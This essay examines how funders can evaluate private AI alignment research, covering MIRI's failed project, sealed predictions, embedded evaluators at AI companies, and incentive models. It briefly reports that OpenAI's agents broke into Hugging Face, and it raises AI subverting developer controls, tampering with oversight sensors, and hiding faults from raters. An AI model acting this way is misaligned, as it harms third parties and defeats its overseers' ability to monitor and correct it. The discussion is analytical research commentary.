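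In a request for donations, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as feeling "less confused each week than the week before". His example was the discovery that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner, but thought the team was on a productive track and would have some before too long. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

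A year later, Soares wrote that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new ideas. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research.

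Funding did not track the reports. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.4 million in 2018 and $4.38 million in 2020. The 2020 grant was about two-thirds of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI had received by that December. An outsider can't tell from the size of the grant whether anybody at Open Philanthropy had seen the private research, or what they thought of it. MIRI also had public research and years of earlier work that a funder might value. When MIRI announced the failure, it skipped its usual winter fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

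Smaller donors had even less evidence. An analyst who reviewed AI safety charities every year, mainly by comparing their papers with their budgets, found almost nothing from MIRI to count for 2018. The analyst pointed out that a group may publish nothing because its results are dangerous, but also because it has no results, its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or they are doing something they want to hide. Donors who fund everyone who says "trust me" will lose money to charlatans, but refusing to fund such groups pushes honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get paid.

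The analyst's most practical suggestion was that large donors could read the private work and endorse it, so that small donors could follow them. The analyst hadn't heard of MIRI having such an arrangement.

### Two teams that look the same

Suppose two teams of ten able, honest researchers start work on the same problem in the same year and publish nothing. Every December, both report steady progress that is slower than they had hoped. After three years, one team has solved half the problems on its internal list, while the other has rebuilt its framework four times and solved none. A funder who can't see their internal work gives each team a 50% chance of being the one that is advancing. To tell them apart, she needs an observation that is more likely from one team than from the other.

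A funder can start by asking the researchers whether they are making progress, but a stuck team can honestly say yes. Each time its members abandon a bad framework, they understand something they didn't before, so they can feel less confused every week without getting closer to a solution. If 90% of advancing teams and 75% of stuck teams would report steady progress, such a report raises the funder's estimate that the team is advancing only from 50% to about 55%.

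Bad news from insiders is more informative than good news. Suppose that 20% of advancing teams would admit that their concrete results were disappointing, and 60% of stuck teams would. A donor who thought a team had a 50% chance of being one of the advancing ones would lower that to 25% after the admission. MIRI's 2019 post contained both good and bad news, and the bad news deserved more weight because a group asking for a million dollars had some reason to leave it out.

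Hiring is weak evidence of progress because most recruits accept the job before they see the research, so their decision mainly reflects the team's reputation. MIRI's research staff grew towards 20 while the project was failing. One of its best-known recruits, the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, came to work on his own long-standing interest in programming languages. Departures are a better signal, because the people who leave have seen the work. If three of the five people who know a project best quit for ordinary jobs, the funder should worry. But departures can come late. Some of MIRI's staff left as it changed direction, when the news was about to become public anyway.

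A team's past record mostly helps in judging a project before it starts. Logical induction showed that MIRI could make progress on problems it had set itself. But the funder has already counted that in her 50%, and both teams might have such a record. A past record is also a weaker guide when the type of work changes. MIRI's new project needed a lot of engineering, and the organisation attributed some of the delay in 2018 to the usual difficulties of software development.

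### A reader who keeps the secret

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement could see the difference between the two teams directly, if she understood the research. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI shows how hard that is, since its reviewers had the papers and still disagreed with MIRI about their value. Someone close enough to the work to follow it easily may also be a friend or former colleague of the team.

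The funder can make the reviewer's task easier by having each team write down its goals for the year, then asking the reviewer in December which ones it reached rather than whether the research is promising. This requires far less shared taste. The reviewer could report publicly, for example, that one team had solved half the problems on its list and the other none, without revealing any of their ideas. This still wouldn't establish that the problems were worth solving.

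The funder should also choose the reviewer and announce the review before it starts. Otherwise a team can have several reviews and mention only the one that went well, and one good review out of many is weak evidence.

### Sealed predictions

A team can also make its own forecasts checkable without revealing them. It writes them in a file and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, but when the team later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file has not changed. A dated copy held by a lawyer would work nearly as well.

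For example, each team seals six predictions about what it will have solved or built within two years. The funder thinks an advancing team would get each one right 60% of the time and a stuck team 25% of the time, independently of the others. If she starts with a 50% estimate that a team is advancing, four correct predictions would raise it to about 90%, because that result is about nine times as likely from an advancing team as from a stuck one. Only one correct prediction would lower it to about 10%.

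Teams could cheat by sealing many files of predictions and opening only the successful ones, so they have to say in advance how many files there are and open them all. They could also predict things that were bound to happen. A confidential reviewer can check for such predictions when the team seals a file. When the team opens it, the reviewer can vouch for any result too sensitive to reveal.

MIRI had tried something close to this in public. Scott Garrabrant, who led its theoretical research, predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in each of five categories, and then scored the published results on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. MIRI reported the following scores.

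| Category | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can trust its successors or helpers | 2 | 1 |
| How an agent can keep its own parts aligned | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The average score was 1.6, compared with a predicted 2.4. But more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores reflected both how much MIRI had achieved and how much it had released. MIRI said the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress. It then stopped making predictions for its published work, because it couldn't predict what it would disclose.

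Sealed predictions about the private work would have avoided this problem, since they don't depend on what the team later decides to publish. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. If MIRI had sealed a list of those feats that November and opened it in December 2020, outsiders could have seen whether the project had failed by MIRI's original standards or whether MIRI had raised its standards as AI advanced. They might also have learned when the project began to fall behind.

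### Releasing some results, and admitting failure

MIRI still published some research. In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote "Embedded Agency", which presents MIRI's theoretical problems as parts of a single difficulty. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new way to describe agents, called Cartesian frames. These publications showed that MIRI's staff were still able and active. Readers could learn little about the private project from them, because MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and because either of the imagined teams could occasionally publish an interesting side result.

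Partial release is a better signal of progress if the team doesn't choose what to release. A funder could number the team's internal write-ups, draw three at random and ask to see them. A confidential reviewer would decide whether any were too dangerous to show the funder. A stuck team would find this hard to fake, because it would have to fill its files with convincing results.

How a funder should interpret a team's silence depends on how willing the team is to announce failure. If similar teams that are stuck admit failure within three years half the time, then three years without an admission raise her estimate that this team is not stuck from 50% to 67%. If they admit it only 10% of the time, her estimate rises to just 53%. Nobody could have known in 2018 how willing MIRI was to admit failure. Its 2020 announcement of failure was good evidence that it was closer to the 50% case than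 the 10% case, so a donor should give its later reports more credit.

But secrecy made the failure much less useful to other people. When a published project fails, outsiders can look for the mistake. MIRI's leaders couldn't tell what had gone wrong, and almost nobody else was in a position to help. Another group could now spend three years on the same idea without knowing that it had been tried. This is probably the policy's most important drawback in a field of long shots, where people learn mostly from projects that didn't work.

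### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies now do a good deal of alignment work that outsiders can't see, and they give some of the same reasons as MIRI for keeping it private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A company also has a product to sell, so readers have more reason to doubt its good news than a nonprofit's.

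In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. Both described access like an employee's. Two months later, their companies had interpreted the promise very differently.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

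On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

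METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that speed up AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and question framing. Approval from a reviewer who would approve of anything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a reviewer's favourable verdicts on a company carry more weight if it has also published an unfavourable one.

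OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
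| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Outside researchers objected that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's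 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

The limits on conversation matter because employees can report things that nobody wrote down. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may say less, which would make an absence of complaints weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

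Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting readers see the gaps. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits "meta-transparency". Readers can then tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look, which they could not do with MIRI's private research.

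Reviewers who are given access also need time to use it. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they had six days on site. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six people who stay for months should do better, and could have the long conversations that MIRI thought its reviewers had lacked in 2016.

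All these evaluators mainly assess whether today's models and safeguards are safe, and nobody has asked them whether a company's more speculative alignment research is making progress. The same access would let them find out. An embedded team could read a research group's goals from a year earlier, check which ones the group had reached, and ask about any projects it had dropped without saying so.

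## Whether visible milestones steer research towards what is easy to show

Even an evaluator with full access to a company can only compare a team's work with its written goals. If the team chose those goals because they would be easy to report on, reading more documents won't reveal what the team left out.

The worry about milestones is that they shift how researchers spend their time. Funders reward results that outsiders can check, but such results are only part of what makes a programme valuable. Because their time is limited, researchers spend more of it on these results, and the rest of the programme suffers.

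The conclusion also assumes, though people rarely say so, that working on checkable results takes time away from the rest of the research. That may be false. Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers became less confused by writing the paper on logical induction. If that is typical, a funder who demands papers also gets clearer thinking.

### An agent with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the argument its standard economic form. They used the example of a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

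In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides his effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker likes the job enough to put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed salary. He doesn't mind how he divides that effort, so he will follow the employer's wishes. The employer can add a bonus that rises with the measured result.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured task is zero. Any positive bonus makes the worker drop the unmeasured task completely, because only time on the measured task earns money. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk, whereas older models explained weak bonuses mainly by workers' dislike of an uncertain income.

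For example, suppose a team of theorists on a flat grant works ten months a year. It spends five months proving theorems, which outsiders can check, and five working out whether its definitions fit real AI systems, which outsiders can't check. Each kind of work is useless without the other, so let the year's value to the funder be the product of the two numbers, 25. The funder then starts renewing grants by the number of theorems. In the strict version of the model, the team now works twelve months, all on theorems, and the value is 12 × 0 = 0. Real researchers care about their subject, so perhaps they spend ten months on theorems and two on definitions. The value is then 20, a fifth less than before, even though the team works two more months and spends twice as long on theorems.

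The loss depends on multiplying the two kinds of work together. If they were added instead, with a month of each worth the same, the value would rise from 10 to 12. Rewarding visible work is therefore most harmful when the invisible work is indispensable. Agent theory is close to that case, because a theorem about the wrong definition is worth very little.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also covered the case where the two tasks help or hinder each other. Leaving out the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is

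b = V₁ − d × V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that the extra hour displaces. Say an hour on theorems is worth 1 and an hour on definitions is worth 3. If each extra hour on theorems displaces half an hour on definitions, b is −0.5, and the funder should discourage theorems. If each extra hour on theorems instead leads the team to spend a quarter of an hour more on definitions, d is −0.25 and b is 1.75. She should then reward theorems by more than they are worth in themselves. Much of the disagreement about milestones is really about whether d is positive or negative, and it probably varies from one programme to another.

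Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry, where companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. But these studies are about how companies organise themselves, and they don't show that rewards have distorted any research. The model also assumes that the employer knows how the worker should divide his time, whereas alignment funders often don't know how researchers should divide theirs.

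### Neglect, Goodhart's law and cheating

People often describe all such problems with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The example of the teachers shows why a more precise description helps.

A teacher offered a bonus for high test scores may spend more hours on basic skills, and her pupils' scores may rise because they really have learned more of them. The test is still accurate, and the harm is in the lessons she no longer gives. Goodhart's law is about the link between the score and education as a whole. Before the bonus, good teachers probably taught everything well, so a high score was a sign of a good education, but afterwards it may only be a sign of drilling. The link can also break when nobody neglects anything. If a funder picks the highest scorer out of 50 programmes, she will partly be picking the luckiest, even if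 none of them has changed its work.

Cheating makes a score poor evidence even of the skill the test measures. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her performance rating.

Alignment research is fairly well protected against cheating when outsiders can rerun the code or have a computer check the proof. These checks don't stop a team from neglecting work that is hard to show, and such neglect is harder to notice than cheating because every result the team reports is genuine.

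### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on natural latents, claimed that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, rather than choosing the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because "this is where the light is".

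He didn't try to prove this in the essay, but referred readers to his earlier posts and to Soares's survey of research proposals. Soares thought the field was neglecting one difficulty in particular, which is that an AI system's abilities may at some point suddenly generalise much further while whatever had kept it aligned does not.

The essay is about how a field could end up this way. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC began with. After a few months she understands much better why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. He gets some simple but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but it is very hard to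 measure how much that progress helps humanity.

This differs from the economists' model because nobody has to respond to a reward. Imagine 100 newcomers, half on problems like Alice's and half on problems like Bob's. Each year, half of the people on the hard problems leave, as do a fifth of those on the easy ones. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones. Four-fifths of those remaining work on easy problems, though nobody switched. As Wentworth acknowledged, the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones.

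He added a psychological explanation. Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how to solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier within seconds. Later she justifies this, for instance by arguing that the easier version is still useful or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

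Some of the essay's readers found this account insightful. One reviewer gave it a negative score, partly because Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who defended ambitious interpretability. Gao's point was that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway, so expecting better from alignment holds it to an unusually high standard.

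The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation. This is the strongest reply, because an easier problem can be the better choice even if it is less likely to matter. Suppose a hard problem has an 80% chance of mattering and a given team has a 2% chance of solving it, while an easier one has a 10% chance of mattering and a 50% chance of being solved. The easier problem gives the team a 5% chance of solving something that matters, against 1.6% for the hard one. The drunk man who searches under the streetlight is foolish only because he knows he lost his keys in the park. Alignment researchers don't know which problems matter, and in 2019 nobody could be sure whether GPT-2's amusing stories were a step towards general AI or a dead end.

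The reply works less well for a whole field than for one researcher. If a hundred people are already working on the easier problem, one more adds little, and the next person may do better to choose the hard problem, even with a 2% chance of success. So a funder needs to know how many people are working on a problem as well as how tractable it is.

The psychological explanation is weaker. Wentworth believes that anyone who loses one justification will quickly find another, but a researcher with good reasons will also have an answer to each objection, so a funder can't tell from the answers which kind of person she is talking to. She would learn more by asking what stopped the researcher. Alice could describe the obstacle in detail after a few months, whereas Carol turned away too soon to say much about it.

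The histories of his two examples don't fully fit the story either. ARC spent years on latent knowledge without solving it, but it didn't give up or settle for easy results, and it says a concrete numerical target improved its work on the underlying theory. Debate was the programme with tangible results, and Beth Barnes's experiments in it uncovered the problem of obfuscated arguments. Two cases prove little about a field, but in both, work that produced something visible led people to a hard problem or helped them stay on it.

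### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving the problems everybody recognises may do active harm.

Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand that it exists, whereas funders care about whether outsiders can check a team's progress. "Visible" and "hidden" are clearer names for Dai's two kinds of problem. Ministers can easily understand that an AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon, though it may be hard to check how far a project has reduced the danger. Few ministers have heard of obfuscated arguments in debate, but mathematicians can check the theorems about them.

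His argument has four steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow its deployment, while they can see that a safety problem is unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it over a problem they can't see.
3. So solving a visible problem removes an obstacle and brings deployment forward, which leaves less time for the hidden ones.
4. Work on highly visible problems therefore has low or even negative value, while making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

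His examples of visible problems include a model that says it wants to exterminate humanity. He was reluctant to give examples of hidden ones because he expected most people to dismiss them or fail to understand them. But *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists many, including the risks that enormous power gained from AI will corrupt the people who hold it and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it.

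Dai also suspects that problems hidden from leaders tend to be hidden from researchers and funders too, and so get little attention. One participant in the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* thought that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition about visible problems. Milestones would strengthen this tendency, because nobody can write a test for a problem they don't know about.

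The most important objection is to the first step. A sceptical reader pointed out that unsolved alignment problems were already obvious, yet companies weren't stopping. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected that competition would push leaders to deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

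Dai answered that his argument still holds if one replaces "visible problems" with problems that are likely to delay deployment. The revised argument is valid, but it may apply to very few problems.

Suppose a good outcome requires solving one visible problem and one hidden one. Extra funding would solve the visible problem in four years instead of six, and each year there is a 10% chance that somebody solves the hidden one. If leaders would wait for the visible solution before deploying, the extra funding lowers the chance of solving the hidden problem in time from 47% to 34%. If they would deploy in year four regardless, it raises the chance of a good outcome from zero to 34%. On these figures, a funder should expect the extra funding to do harm on balance only if she is more than 73% sure that leaders would wait.

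A different critic argued that many visible problems don't delay dangerous AI, even when they are unsolved. Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The critic replied that without Carlsmith, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The critic also thought that the best time to work on a danger is once it is visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai's comparison assumes that visible and hidden problems are equally tractable, and they usually aren't.

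Dai himself raised another objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano. Solving a hidden problem may require solving visible ones first, so people may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai responded by asking whether some problems are even less visible than aligning stronger models, and so safer and more valuable to work on.

One reader was suspicious of Dai's argument because it treats a plainly good act as bad on the grounds that other people will react badly to it. Dai replied that the usual case against speeding up AI has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if someone deploys it too early. The reader was more concerned that the usual solutions to visible problems make the hidden ones worse. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers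 and might also teach it to hide its faults from the raters.

The parties probably disagree less about the logic than about which problems leaders can already see or will notice in time. Some commenters expected the dangers to become obvious as AI improves. Dai is much less hopeful that the philosophical ones will. He has since suggested telling leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't base decisions on the visible ones alone. This avoids having to explain each problem, but it gives leaders no way to tell when it is safe to go ahead.

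A funder can use the argument without deciding whether it is right. Before paying for a milestone, she can ask whether anyone would really postpone a release if the problem stayed unsolved. If not, Dai's objection doesn't apply to that milestone.

### Late recognition in other sciences

If early signals underrate unusual work, funders who rely on them will underfund it even if every researcher ignores the incentives. In a 2017 study of scientific articles published in 2001, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tested whether early signals do underrate such work. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list brought together journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of more distant journals.

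Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most-cited 1%, but less likely to be there based on only their first few years of citations. They tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and much of their recognition came from other fields. Their citation counts also varied more.

The delay in recognising novel hits can reverse a funder's ranking of novel and ordinary papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novel papers and 1% of ordinary ones eventually become hits, but after three years only one in five of the novel hits is recognisable, compared with three in five of the ordinary hits. A funder who counts hits at year three finds that 0.4% of novel papers and 0.6% of ordinary ones are hits, so she moves her money to the group that eventually produces fewer.

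AI has its own example of a slow start in backpropagation, the calculation used to train nearly all neural networks. A participant in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* noted that its modern form existed by 1970, but that researchers first applied it to neural networks in 1982. A reviewer in 1975 could not have known what it was for. The same reviewer would also have seen hundreds of other ideas with no obvious use, most of which never found one.

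The citation study is evidence that early measures miss some of the best work, but it doesn't show that scientists avoid such work because of the measures. Better evidence that they do comes from the Howard Hughes study, in which scientists with more patient funding produced more hits and more flops, and from the finding that reviewers mark down very novel proposals.

This carries over only partly to alignment, because even late citations are weak evidence of relevance in that field. Waiting many years for recognition may also be impossible if very capable AI arrives sooner. Most novel papers never become hits, so a funder shouldn't treat strangeness or neglect as a sign of quality.

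### Research without checks also drifts

Researchers who never have to show anything can go wrong too. MIRI's leaders couldn't say why their private project had failed, and Lakatos thought Carnap's programme had drifted without its members noticing.

People who sympathise with Dai see the difficulty. One of them, who had given up a lot of income to work on neglected problems, asked how anybody could know which people working on hidden problems were achieving something "and which are just wasting time". Another participant, who admitted to being uncomfortably stuck on promoting their own framework, was advised for their own good to treat it as a hypothesis and show some visible benefits before trying to convert others.

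Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed salary depends on an employer who knows how the worker should divide his time and a worker who divides it as asked. Alignment researchers on unconditional grants have to find the right division themselves, with little feedback. They may drift towards work that interests them or that their friends admire, which could be as far from the final goal as any work a milestone would have encouraged.

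Setting a milestone and going without one each risk a different kind of error, and which risk is larger depends on the programme. A milestone does more good when the team has no other way of finding out that it is wrong. It does more harm when it takes time from indispensable work, and when many other people are already pursuing the same kind of result. ARC's target probably belongs mostly to the first case, while counting theorems in a programme whose definitions nobody has examined belongs to the second.

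### What funders can do about it

**Several proxies.** A team that has to produce theorems, working code and convincing forecasts can't succeed by doing only one of them. But several measures that miss the same work are little better than one. In the earlier example, counting the pages, citations and talks that come from the theorems would still leave the work on definitions unrewarded.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should reward a task less when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. Measuring the hard-to-measure tasks better therefore makes it safer to reward the easily measured ones. A funder should spend her evaluation budget on the part of the work she understands least. Instead of having the proofs checked more thoroughly, she could pay three outsiders to spend a week each year trying to break the team's definitions. Even a rough measure would give the team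 some reason to spend time on the definitions.

A funder could vary her proxies by naming five things she cares about and drawing two by lot at the end of the year for close inspection. Teams that don't know which two will be drawn have reason to attend to all five. This works well against cheating and last-minute polishing, but it doesn't help with anything missing from the list, and it makes progress harder to compare from year to year. She should announce the list and the lottery in advance, since researchers will reasonably suspect a funder who changes the test after seeing the results. The proposal to give alignment auditing a shared score would benefit from a similar approach, with new planted flaws in each round.

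The funder can also reduce the reward for visible work without abolishing it. If she agrees to read only one result per team each year, a second paper brings the team no further reward, so the team loses less by spending that time on work she can't see. She would learn less, though probably not much less if the results are of the same kind.

**Paying for negative results.** By the end of Wentworth's story, Alice understands well why her problem is hard, but nobody pays her for that. If she could get another grant by writing down what she tried and exactly where it failed, she would have something to show, and the next person wouldn't start from nothing. In the example of the 100 newcomers, if 35% of the people on hard problems left each year instead of half, about 14 would remain after three years instead of 6.

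Failures are easy to produce, so a funder who pays for every failed attempt will soon be paying for attempts that nobody expected to work. She can ask a few outsiders to estimate each approach's chance of success in advance, and pay most for the failures that surprise them. She can also prefer failures that rule out a whole class of approaches, as the Löbian obstacle did for a certain kind of agent.

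**Funding some people without milestones.** Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the two are equally able. The employer can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results and give the second a fixed salary. An alignment group could set its mathematicians milestones for proofs and pay a few colleagues, with no targets, to question the definitions.

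This requires tasks that can be separated. Barnes found the flaw in debate by running debates, and someone paid only to reflect on the method might have missed it. Separation may become easier as AI systems take over more of the proving, because people will then mostly do the work that is hard to measure.

It also matters whom the funder chooses, because she has given up most of her chances to correct a mistake later, and few people have a proven record on the hard problems of alignment. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and encourage them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He believes such people see ways into the hard problems that others don't. A reviewer of the essay was unimpressed by the proposal to recruit cleverer people, and a separate community would also have fewer critics.

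A limited commitment reduces the risk. A funder might put a fifth of her budget into a few people for five years each, with no milestones, and ask each of them for a short private note every six months on what they tried and why they dropped it. She would not use the notes to decide on payments during that time. At the end she could give them to a reader outside the field, who would try to identify when each person stopped working on the original problem and whether they noticed.
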